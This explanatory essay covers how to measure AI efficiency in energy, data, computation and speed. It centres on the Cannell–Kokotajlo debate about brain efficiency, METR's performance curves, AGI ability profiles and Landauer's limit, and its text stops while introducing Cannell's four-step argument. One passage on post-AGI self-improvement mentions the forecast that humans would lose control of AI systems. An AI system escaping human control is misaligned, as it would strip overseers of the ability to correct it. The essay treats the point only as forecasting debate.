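# Measuring the cognitive efficiency of AI: data, energy, computation and speed

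## The argument over which kind of efficiency matters

The cognitive efficiency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its performance per unit of some resource, such as energy, computation, time or data. It is usually compared with the efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Machines are more efficient than the brain on some measures and less efficient on others. For example, a computer multiplies long numbers far faster than any person, but a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on.

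Forecasters want to know which of these gaps matter for when machines will match people and for what happens afterwards. In January 2022, Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that the brain's efficiency matters a great deal for both. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed with nearly all of Cannell's numbers but replied in the comments that most of this efficiency does not matter.

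### The basic terms

Efficiency is performance divided by the amount of a resource used to achieve it. A delivery van may deliver more parcels per litre of fuel than a motorcycle but take more minutes per parcel. "More efficient" therefore means little until the speaker names both the resource and the performance.

Energy efficiency is the number of operations, or completed tasks, per joule. If two machines translate the same page equally well, but one uses 50 joules and the other 500, the first is ten times as energy-efficient. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so a gap of 10³ is three orders of magnitude. Computation means the number of arithmetic operations a system carries out, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Multiplying two decimal numbers takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a thousand seconds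 performs 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. Someone who passes a driving test after 40 hours of practice is 100 times as data-efficient at that task as a machine that needs 4,000 hours. For language models, experience is usually measured in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

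A neural network learns mostly by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers that people often compare loosely to the brain's synapses. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, sets the parameters by having the model predict a large body of data. For example, the model should give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward instead of imitating examples. A program learning an Atari game this way tries moves and comes to favour those that raise its score. In-context learning does not change the parameters. If a user pastes the rules of an invented card game into the prompt, the model plays by them for as long as they stay there.

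Every learner has priors, which are the things it knows or assumes before it starts a task. For example, a person opening an unfamiliar board game already expects turns, rules and a winner.

The resources used to train a system are separate from those used to run it. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 10¹³ FLOP to produce an answer. The developer trains the model once, however many copies then run, and the total computation spent on answers matches that of training only after a hundred billion answers. People also use resources both while growing up and while working, but an adult can't be copied. A surprising number of comparisons set a machine's whole training run against a person's afternoon of work, which counts training for the machine but leaves out the person's upbringing.

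A binding constraint is the resource whose shortage limits progress. In a bakery with one oven and plenty of flour, the oven is the binding constraint, because the bakery could make more bread with a second oven but not with more flour. A comparison sheet is a record that compares two learners on the same terms. It lists the task, the level reached, the resource used, what the count includes, and the priors. For the two drivers above, the task would be the test, the level reached a pass, and the resource hours of practice, counting only time at the wheel. The human driver's priors would include years of watching traffic from the back seat.

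### Cannell's argument from the brain

Cannell broke efficiency into six measures, from energy to software, and compared the brain with known physical limits on several of them. He did this to make a forecast. People define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, by parity with the brain, he observed, so it matters how much room there is to improve on the brain.

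If the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could still improve by about that much after machines reached parity with the brain. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the rates of progress of the time, or much less if AI systems sped up the work themselves, which forecasters call a hard takeoff. If the brain is already close to the limits, reaching parity would use up most of the room for improvement. AGI would then become feasible only near the end of Moore's Law, the decades-long trend of packing more transistors onto chips, and later improvement would be slower.

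Cannell concluded that the brain is near the limits of efficiency for its size, within about an order of magnitude on energy. Its signals run about a million times slower than a computer's, but he judged this a sensible tradeoff at 10 watts (lower than the usual figure of 20), because a slow machine can have a huge memory and use all of it at once. He also concluded that economically efficient AGI would have to become "neuromorphic", or built like the brain, with memory and processing in the same place.

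He was less definite about data. He found machines roughly level with people in image recognition and, by one way of counting, in the board game Go, but well behind in language. Yet he granted that learning quickly from limited data is "much of what we mean when we say a human is smart".

In April 2023, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputed Cannell's energy analysis. The same month, a reader who could not judge the analysis himself announced a $250 prize for checking Cannell's claims. Kokotajlo's objection did not depend on an error in the physics, since he could accept all of Cannell's numbers and still deny that the conclusion followed from them.

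### EfficientZero-9000

The complete copy of the thread omits the commenters' names, but the critic is clearly Daniel Kokotajlo. The critic linked to an earlier essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, and Cannell's reply treated it as the critic's own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which posted the essay in January 2021, names Kokotajlo as its author.

Kokotajlo's comment rested on a thought experiment about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level from two hours of play. He imagined a distant successor, "EfficientZero-9000", that uses ten thousand times as much energy per computation as John von Neumann, a mathematician known for his speed of thought, but is smarter than him in every way and thinks a thousand times faster. Kokotajlo suggested that nobody would care about the machine's energy use. He concluded that energy efficiency is "not relevant to predicting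 the future of AGI", and added that data efficiency seemed to be the only kind that plausibly was.

The example shows that if AI's builders can pay the electricity bill, its size doesn't affect a forecast of what AI will be able to do. But the example assumes that they can pay, so it would take separate evidence to establish whether energy limits AI in practice.

Cannell answered that he was partly trying to "taboo" the word "smarter", which on LessWrong means saying what one means without using the word. He then tried to put numbers on the imaginary machine and found that the description fitted two quite different machines.

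The machine's power draw depends on whether the factor of ten thousand applies to total power or to energy per computation, and the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand. If the brain uses 10 watts and the machine draws ten thousand times that in total, it uses 100 kilowatts. Since it also thinks a thousand times faster than von Neumann, each thought takes only ten times the energy it took him. Cannell pointed out that such a machine would be more efficient than the system he expected, a thousand brain-sized agents sharing a megawatt. But if each computation takes ten thousand times as much energy, running a thousand times faster raises the total to 100 megawatts. Kokotajlo's phrase "per computation" fits this larger figure better.

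Cannell also doubted the speed. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI runs, could by his estimate match the brain's rate of arithmetic, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs. About a thousand GPUs together could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at human speed, rather than one copy at a thousand times human speed.

He offered a counterexample to the claim that energy efficiency is always irrelevant. A design that used 10⁹ times the brain's energy would probably cost too much for anyone to train. If the brain uses 10 watts, that design would need ten gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

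Kokotajlo replied that an AI that consumed 10⁹ kilograms of cheese per second would not be viable either, yet nobody forecasts AI by its cheese efficiency, because no design anyone would build comes near that limit. He accepted that a 10⁹-fold energy gap would be a problem but said that a 10³-fold gap would not, and by Cannell's own account GPUs were only about a factor of 10² behind. Cannell agreed with all of these figures and wrote that he could no longer see any real disagreement, except that Kokotajlo wanted to call this state of affairs "not relevant".

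Kokotajlo acknowledged that two other commenters, Vaniver and Steven Byrnes, had made similar points. One objection in the thread, apparently Vaniver's, was that efficiency is a ratio, so it depends on the choice of denominator. Birds fly more miles per calorie than planes, but jet fuel is cheap, and a traveller from New York to London cares about how many hours the trip takes. The brain might be as efficient as possible by one denominator and inefficient by another, and much of the value of AI might come from changing the denominator.

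### Where the two men ended

Much of the disagreement was over the word "relevant". Cannell called a quantity relevant if a bad enough value of it would stop AI. Kokotajlo called it relevant only if it was a "taut" (binding) constraint at the values that real designs were likely to have. Energy passes Cannell's test, but so does cheese, because a design that needed too much cheese would also be unworkable. Kokotajlo's test is more useful for forecasting, and Cannell largely conceded that energy fails it. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that energy was probably not a taut constraint on early AGI, and he named missing knowledge of algorithms as the main obstacle. He did expect energy to make up a growing share of computing costs later, and it could become a taut constraint once others ease.

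They still disagreed about the range between the figures they shared. Cannell argued that AGI has to compete with human workers and so cannot be ten thousand times less energy-efficient than they are, the ratio in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. He reasoned that energy makes up about 0.1 percent of a worker's cost, so a machine needing a thousand times the energy would spend the whole wage on power. This limit is less certain than it looks. In another comment, Cannell put a worker's cost at four or five orders of magnitude above the cost of the raw energy, which would raise the limit to 10⁴ or 10⁵. The limit also assumes that the machine does one ordinary worker's job, and a machine that outthinks von Neumann would earn a good deal more.

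Another commenter suggested that the two disagreed about what comes after AGI. Rapid self-improvement might stall at roughly a billion brains' worth of computing until the machines could expand the world's energy supply. Kokotajlo thought humans would have lost control long before then. He also denied that energy measured what mattered, noting that SpaceX's staff burn about as many calories as the same number of high-school students.

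The exchange ended amicably. Cannell explained that by "brain-like" he had mainly meant hardware that combines memory and processing. Kokotajlo said he would not have objected if the original post had been worded that way, but he kept his view of energy. He still suspected they disagreed about timelines and takeoff, though he was no longer sure.

The remark about data efficiency received no such scrutiny. Kokotajlo had given it one sentence, hedged with "plausibly", and his essay from the previous year shows why. There he argued that a property of the brain is a reason to expect advanced AI late only if AI needs that property and engineers are unlikely to find it soon after networks match the brain in size and training time. He then made the best case he could that data efficiency meets both conditions. He argued that managing a company or designing a new chip offers few examples to learn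 from, so a slow learner's skills would be out of date by the time it had them, or its mistakes while learning would cost too much. He added that decades of research had not closed the gap with people, and that the trend suggested larger networks alone would not close it either.

He called this a good argument but said he did not accept it yet. He had not checked its claims, and some looked false to him. He also suspected that a critic in 1895 could have made an equally good argument against powered flight by citing birds' energy efficiency and their control in the air. Aircraft turned out not to need that efficiency, and control was easier than it had looked.

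The dispute returned in 2026, this time over whether AI's need for so much data shows that something fundamental is missing. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubted that models had become much better at learning from little data, as opposed to being trained on far more and better data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argued instead that the gap can be explained away.

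## How to replace "smarter" with measurable quantities

When Cannell told Kokotajlo that he wanted to "taboo" the word "smarter", he was using a method from *Taboo Your Words*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum LessWrong. The name comes from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying obvious clues like "bat" or "pitch". In Yudkowsky's version, people in an argument stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, and instead say what they would expect to observe.

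His main example is the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says the fall produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says it produces no auditory experience, and they can both be right. If they then disagree about "acoustic vibrations", they can ban that phrase too and talk about pressure waves in the air.

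The method can also uncover a disagreement. Two people might both call Socrates "human" although only one of them expects him to die after drinking hemlock. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He thought they might disagree considerably if they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term "artificial intelligence".

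He advised against starting with a definition, because a definition often introduces another word that is just as vague. Defining "smarter" as "having greater cognitive ability", for example, doesn't tell anyone what to measure. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had already compiled 71 definitions of "intelligence". *Rationalist Taboo*, a short entry on LessWrong, compares the method with what philosophers call "unpacking", which also means expanding a doubtful term into its parts rather than just replacing it with a synonym.

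The method doesn't tell anyone which observations matter, though. Somebody who replaced "smarter" with "has a larger head" would be obeying the rule.

### EfficientZero-9000 without the word

Kokotajlo imagined a machine that was "qualitatively smarter" than John von Neumann "in every way", thought a thousand times faster, and used ten thousand times as much energy per computation. Turning each of these descriptions into a measurable quantity takes a different amount of work.

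The energy claim needs the least further definition. We have to define one computation in a brain and in a chip, then measure the joules each takes. The comparison would still be somewhat imprecise, since Cannell treated one signal at a synapse as equivalent to anywhere from one to a handful of simple arithmetic operations.

"Thinks a thousand times faster" can mean two measurable things. The machine might solve a problem in 29 seconds as well as von Neumann did in eight hours. Or it might finish a thousand such problems in eight hours, as a thousand von Neumanns could, each working at his normal speed. The difference matters whenever each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof.

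A machine that is "smarter in every way" would do better on every possible task. Nobody can test every task, so the comparison needs a fixed list, such as a hundred named problems in mathematics, physics and engineering, with a month allowed for each. "Qualitatively" smarter means that the machine would also solve some problems that von Neumann would not solve however long he had. An experimenter can't give a person unlimited time, but can check whether more time still improves the person's results.

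A program's measured performance can depend heavily on how its scores across games are summarised. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) reported that EfficientZero achieved a mean of 194.3 percent of human performance across the games, but a median of 109.0 percent. The same results can be described as nearly twice human performance or slightly above it, because very high scores on some games pull up the mean.

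Without the banned words, Kokotajlo's sentence makes four claims about the joules used per operation, the hours before an answer, the number of listed problems solved, and the problems the person never solves. Energy and time are resources, and the problems solved are the performance.

### Six measures, mostly of resources

Cannell's breakdown in *Brain Efficiency* is much stronger on resources than on performance. It has six measures.

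| Measure | Unit |
|---|---|
| Energy | Operations per joule |
| Space | Operations per square or cubic millimetre |
| Speed | Delay on important learned tasks |
| Circuit | Size and number of steps needed for basic tasks such as visual recognition |
| Data | Samples, observations or bits needed to reach a given level of circuit efficiency |
| Software | How well the learned algorithms suit important tasks (no unit) |

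Higher numbers are better on the energy and space measures, while lower numbers are better on speed, circuits and data. Anyone averaging the six into one figure must therefore first decide how many joules a second of delay is worth.

Cannell estimated that the brain is 10 to 100 times larger than it strictly needs to be, and attributed this partly to heat. If the brain's radius shrank tenfold and it still used 10 watts, the same heat would have to leave through a hundredth of the surface area. If it could lose heat only by radiation, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A commenter objected that a fluid can carry heat to a larger surface elsewhere, as blood carries it to the skin. Cannell agreed that this might gain a factor of ten.

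Cannell used vision as his example for circuits. People recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step between brain regions takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes roughly a dozen to a hundred steps. Cannell concluded that the brain uses nearly the smallest number of steps possible. One commenter replied that there might be an algorithm that needs far fewer operations in total but a thousand steps in sequence. A brain would take ten seconds to run it, so it would never have evolved, but a computer could run it easily. This is a good objection because an algorithm with few sequential steps can still need many operations, and the brain's slowness forces it to favour few steps.

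The energy measure, operations per joule, has a related gap because it counts wasted and useful operations equally. Another commenter noted that people and GPT-3 are both very wasteful at arithmetic compared with a processor's built-in instructions, and that other tasks may be similar. Cannell agreed about arithmetic and limited his claims to the kinds of tasks brains evolved for.

Waste of this kind belongs under software efficiency. Cannell says in a footnote that he did not consider this, meaning the algorithms people use to discover theories of physics, design new learning methods or think more rationally about investing. Von Neumann was famous for doing those things well, though his brain presumably used about as much power as his colleagues' and his neurons presumably fired no faster. Most of what "qualitatively smarter" refers to therefore falls under software efficiency, the one measure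 for which Cannell gave no number.

One commenter argued that von Neumann showed that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive than another using the same amount of energy. Cannell denied this and said he had mentioned von Neumann only as evidence that brains can learn reasonably efficient circuits for numerical work. Another commenter credited von Neumann and the mathematician Ramanujan with running a better algorithm on ordinary hardware. None of the other five measures could settle the disagreement, because von Neumann and an ordinary colleague would score roughly the same on all of them.

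Cannell brought software back in April 2023, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. There he wrote that a system's total intelligence, *I*, is limited by something like the smaller of two products:

*I*/FLOP × FLOP/joule × joules

*I*/FLOP × FLOP/dollar × dollars

The first factor in each line is software efficiency, the second is hardware efficiency and the third is the budget. Suppose a laboratory has enough energy for 10²⁴ FLOP but only enough money for 10²³. Money then limits the computation, and cheaper electricity helps only to the extent that it lowers the bill. Better software would help whether money or energy were the limit, because software efficiency appears in both lines. Cannell wrote that most of the uncertainty about very rapid improvement seemed to lie in software, although he thought a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude was unlikely.

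The formula also requires a definition of *I*. Cannell proposed the mutual information between the actions open to an agent now and the observable future states of the world, which is roughly how much knowing the action would tell an observer about what happens later. A president's decisions reveal much more about the future than a thermostat's setting, which reveals something about the temperature of one room. This quantity is well defined in principle, but it would be extremely hard to measure for a person choosing a career or a model answering questions. The formula is a useful way to account for efficiency, but it still lacks a practical measure of performance.

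### Performance as a curve

The number of operations is a poor measure of performance, since a chip can carry out 10¹⁷ of them and still return a wrong answer. A task score is better, but it usually depends on how many resources the system is allowed to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore describes performance with two curves. The curve *s*_A(*x*) gives the score an AI agent reaches after using an amount *x* of a resource, and *s*_H(*x*) gives the score a human reaches. The amount can be in dollars, hours or tokens, as long as both curves use the same unit.

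In this invented example, the score is the percentage by which an agent or a programmer speeds up a piece of software.

| Spending | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| Human | 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 |

At a budget of $100, the agent scores three times as high as the human, but at $10,000 the human scores much higher. The agent reaches a score of 30 at a tenth of the human's cost, but there is no cost ratio for a score of 60 because the agent never reaches it. These are all correct answers to which is better, and any of them could appear in a headline.

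The invented curves have the shape that METR considers typical of most tasks today, with agents ahead on small budgets and humans ahead on large ones. METR also points out that the most common way to report results, a score at one fixed budget, works well only if the curve has flattened by then. But in many published results, scores keep rising by a roughly constant amount each time spending grows by the same factor.

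The curves also give "qualitatively smarter" a testable meaning. A new system is smarter in this sense if it has a higher ceiling, reaching scores that the old system could not reach at any price. If it only matches the old system's scores at a tenth of the cost, its whole curve has moved to the left and it is simply cheaper. METR sees some reason to think that new generations of models typically gain more at high spending, and quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues that attributed the gains between generations mainly to "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency".

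METR's "time horizon", a well-known measure of performance, is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The hours describe how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the system works. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in four minutes, or cost more than a person would. The system's own time and cost have to be measured separately.

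The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence joins many smaller intellects into a system that greatly outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Speed moves the curve to the left when the resource is measured in hours. Collective superintelligence mostly means doing more work at once, as with the thousand brain-sized agents that Cannell expected a thousand GPUs to run. EfficientZero-9000 has both speed and quality, though the two men argued mostly about its energy use. Bostrom's definition of quality still contains the word "smarter", so measuring it requires the list of tasks and the ceiling.

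### Profiles of abilities

When people use a system for thousands of tasks, its score on one of them measures little of what it can do. One solution is to score a range of abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns 10 points out of 100 to each of ten abilities, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model in human intelligence testing. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

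On this scale GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from new experience. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, even though it would start each day with no memory of what it did the day before.

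The abilities are weighted equally because the score is meant to favour breadth, not because anyone has found that they matter equally. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 percent to 52 percent. An employer who wanted help with single questions could reasonably give memory storage almost no weight, while one who wanted an AI colleague for a year might give it nearly all the weight.

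Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* has a different list of ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Learning is a separate ability here, which makes the list more convenient for studying data efficiency, but knowledge and speed are not. The paper also proposes comparing each system with the range of results from a broad sample of adults, instead of with one threshold. A system might then be described as better than 90 percent of adults at reasoning and worse than 80 percent at learning.

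Two careful groups chose different lists, which is a little awkward but not fatal. Both lists come from research on people, whose abilities occur together in familiar combinations. A person who can explain a legal contract can almost certainly remember having read it yesterday, so designers of tests for people have little need to check. A language model can explain the contract yet have no memory of reading it the day before.

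### Whether one number is enough

Lists of ten abilities would be unnecessary if a single number predicted all of them. One number does surprisingly well in people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by tabulating many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and calculating how much of the variation one underlying quantity would explain.

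Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a single component explained about 80 percent of the variation among language models on a set of common benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Scores were strongly related in both studies, but the studies differ on whether the variation beyond a single component is worth tracking.

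Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, bases its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one number can summarize a model's capability. The index assigns each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, using the values that best fit the published scores. When *C* equals *D*, the model's expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of one, the expected score rises to 73 percent when *C* is one unit above *D*, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models and benchmarks connect them. It also accounts for scores bunching together near 100 percent.

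An index that assumes a single dimension can't show that there is only one. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for others in 2025 and again found one large component, which he called general capability. He named the next largest "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high in Claudiness were better at long computer tasks than their general capability suggested, and worse at vision and some mathematics. That difference might matter to a buyer choosing between two models with the same index score.

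We should also expect a large general factor whatever the structure of the models' abilities, because the tables mix small and large models, and old and new ones. When developers spend more on training, they usually improve many things at once, so the scores rise together. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18 because both increase with age, not because they depend on the same ability. Correlations among models of similar age and size would be far more informative, as would correlations among pupils of the same age.

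The general factor is even less useful for comparing a model with a person. It describes how models differ from one another, and a person may not fit that pattern. An 18-year-old would score far below most recent language models on a test of general knowledge, but could learn the routine of a new job within a week and remember it months later. Averaging the results for knowledge and learning would hide this difference.

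Even a good index can have units of unequal size. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that a typical benchmark score, such as the fraction of a mixed set of tasks completed, can loosely rank models and show when one passes a milestone, but the size of the gap between two scores is much less reliable. A rise from 40 to 50 percent may be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 80 to 90, depending on which tasks the benchmark includes. METR similarly notes that raising reliability from 95 to 100 percent can be worth far more than raising it from 40 to 45. It suggests counting "nines" instead, so that 90 percent reliability counts as one, 99 percent as two and 99.9 percent as three.

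Efficiency is a ratio, so it depends heavily on what the score measures and how it is scaled. If one model scores 40 percent using 10 joules and another scores 80 percent using 40 joules, the first gets twice as many percentage points per joule. But that is weak evidence of greater efficiency if the first model answered only the easy questions. Dividing Epoch's index by joules is no better, because the index has no natural zero. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to one model and 150 to another, and other values would have worked equally well. Choosing different values could change how many times more efficient one model appears than another.

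We can avoid this problem by fixing the level of performance and comparing the resources each model needs to reach it. If two models must get the same 40 questions right, and one uses 10 joules while the other uses 25, the second needs 2.5 times as much energy. This ratio doesn't depend on how much harder question 41 is.

### Four tests of a breakdown

A breakdown of "smarter" can look precise and still be useless. Four tests catch the most common faults.

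Every part of the replacement for "smarter" should be measurable without first deciding who is smart. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence don't meet this standard if a reader takes them as a set of measurements. The reader can time speed and count intellects, but has to judge whether a system is smarter to decide whether it has higher quality. Replacing "quality" with "solves problems on this list that no person has solved in a year" fixes this.

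An efficiency measure should not count the same quantity twice. Speed already supplies up to 10 of the 100 points in the Hendrycks score, so dividing each system's score by the time it spends on an answer would reward the faster system twice. Anyone who wants to compare two systems by "intelligence per second" in this way should first remove speed from the score.

The breakdown should state the trade-offs between its parts. Cannell described these with a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. For example, a heavier car is safer but burns more fuel. By his estimate, a machine equivalent to the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed of roughly a kilohertz, about 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and about 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. If the breakdown leaves out this relationship, it could list 10 watts under energy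 and a gigahertz under speed, a combination that no one could build.

Finally, the breakdown should name any factors it does not measure. Someone who concludes that a GPU and a brain are roughly equal in intelligence because they perform roughly the same number of operations per second has left out software without saying so. Cannell includes software efficiency in his list and says that he did not analyse it, but people who quote his first five measures as if they were the whole of intelligence leave it out. The effect of the unmeasured factors can be very large, as the gap between von Neumann and his colleagues suggests.

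None of these tests shows which measure matters most. Head size passes all four if the person with the larger head admits that it leaves out everything except size. The tests only ensure that two people who disagree about a measure are disagreeing about the same thing.

### The comparison sheet

A comparison also needs two specific learners, because "AI" and "a human" each cover a wide range. Kimi K2 and an 18-year-old make a convenient pair. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. The model is more than a year old, but its technical report gives the numbers needed for a comparison, which many developers of stronger models keep secret.

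Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its designers divided much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few experts to process each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much arithmetic it does. Moonshot AI pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

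The 18-year-old is a fair match for a general-purpose model because they have finished a general upbringing but have not yet trained for a profession. For simplicity, we assume this person has an ordinary secondary education and reads English fluently.

The five lines of the sheet then look like this.

| Line | Kimi K2 | 18-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A written task, with instructions that state the budget and how answers will be scored | The same task and instructions |
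| Level reached | A pass mark fixed in advance | The same pass mark |
| Resource | One of joules, FLOP, hours or tokens | The same resource in the same unit |
| What the count includes | Either the work on this task alone, or that work plus all training | Either the work on this task alone, or that work plus 18 years of upbringing |
| Priors | The design of the network and, if the count covers only this task, everything learned in training | The brain as the genes build it and, if the count covers only this task, everything learned since birth |

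The task has to be a written one because the July 2025 model handles only text. It can't fry an egg, for example, so it has no efficiency on that task. The right entry is "level not reached" rather than zero, because a zero would imply that its efficiency had been measured.

The instructions state the budget because METR warns that both people and agents may work differently if they expect to have a day rather than a week. The count should also include failed attempts. METR describes a measure by Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $2 and works one time in five, a correct answer costs $10 on average. Someone must also be able to tell which attempt was correct, and if a person has to check them, the count should include the cost of that person's time.

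The last two lines cause the most trouble because the same experience can appear in either. Suppose both learners read the rules of an unfamiliar card game and then play it correctly. If the sheet counts only the data used for this task, each learner has used perhaps a thousand tokens of rules, and they look equally data-efficient. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens then count as priors, as do the teenager's years of playing other games. If the sheet also counts training and upbringing, the gap in data efficiency is enormous. Either count is legitimate as long as the sheet uses it for both learners.

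## How to measure energy use and tell when it is a limit

The resource line of the comparison sheet can record energy in joules, and there are three ways to measure its use. Operations per joule describes the hardware, as the number of elementary steps a brain or chip performs with each joule. Joules per completed task also depends on how many steps the system needs. Joules to train is the energy used to make the system able to do the task. People call all three "energy efficiency", although the brain can do better than an AI system on one and much worse on another.

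### Three ways to rank a brain and a chip

Multiplying two four-digit numbers shows how much the ranking of a brain and a chip can change. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ simple operations per second on 20 watts, a rough but common estimate, and a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 1 kilowatt. The brain then performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule and the chip performs 4 × 10¹¹, so the brain is about 125 times better on this measure.

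An adult with pencil and paper might take two minutes to do the multiplication. In that time the brain uses 2,400 joules and performs about 10¹⁷ operations. The chip has circuits built for multiplying, so it needs one operation and 2.5 × 10⁻¹² joules. Measured in joules per completed task, the chip is about 10¹⁵ times more efficient. Its figure leaves out the energy needed to fetch the numbers and the instruction, which is more than the multiplication itself uses. But even if those overheads raised the chip's energy use a thousandfold, it would still be about a trillion times more efficient.

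Kimi K2 runs on the same kind of chip but loses most of this advantage because it works through the sum in text. It performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so 500 tokens of working take 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. This uses 80 joules if the chip runs at its full sustained rate, or 800 joules if it runs at only a tenth of that rate while generating text.

| Measure | Brain | Kimi K2 | Chip's own multiplier |
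|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹¹ or less | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Joules per multiplication | 2,400 | 80 to 800 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹², before overheads |
| Joules to train | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹³ | none |

The first row is the least reliable because nobody has settled what counts as one operation in a brain. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, note that we may not know the brain's efficiency until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP. They cite an estimate that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The estimate is based on the energy use of a project to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) objected to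 Cannell's comparison of GPUs with brains, calling FLOP/s and synaptic operations "fundamentally incomparable".

Joules per completed task avoids this problem, because measuring it takes only an energy meter and a marked answer. But we have to decide which joules to count. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain's energy use varies little between different kinds of activity. The person would therefore have used most of the 2,400 joules even if they had been daydreaming instead of multiplying. We could count everything the brain used in those two minutes, or only the small extra amount used for multiplying. Chips also draw power when idle, so we have to make the same choice for them.

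The energy per task also depends on how many copies of a model run together. Cannell estimated that a GPU system simulating a single brain-sized network would use almost 3 kilojoules just to read all the connection strengths from memory once. Doing so a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. If a thousand copies shared each reading, the power needed would fall to 300 watts per copy. The brain stores connection strengths at the synapses and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, so by Cannell's estimate it moves about 10,000 times fewer values.

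### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some operations. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt.

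The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit that may be 0 or 1 always leaves it at 0, so two possible states of the memory become one. The total number of possible states of the memory and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain states, which means they take up heat. Ordinary computing erases bits constantly. For example, a machine that replaces two eight-bit numbers with an eight-bit sum loses eight bits, so it must release at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat.

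### Why Cannell put the brain near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell concluded that the brain's energy use is within about an order of magnitude of the least a working computer needs. He put that limit far above Landauer's minimum. His argument has four steps.

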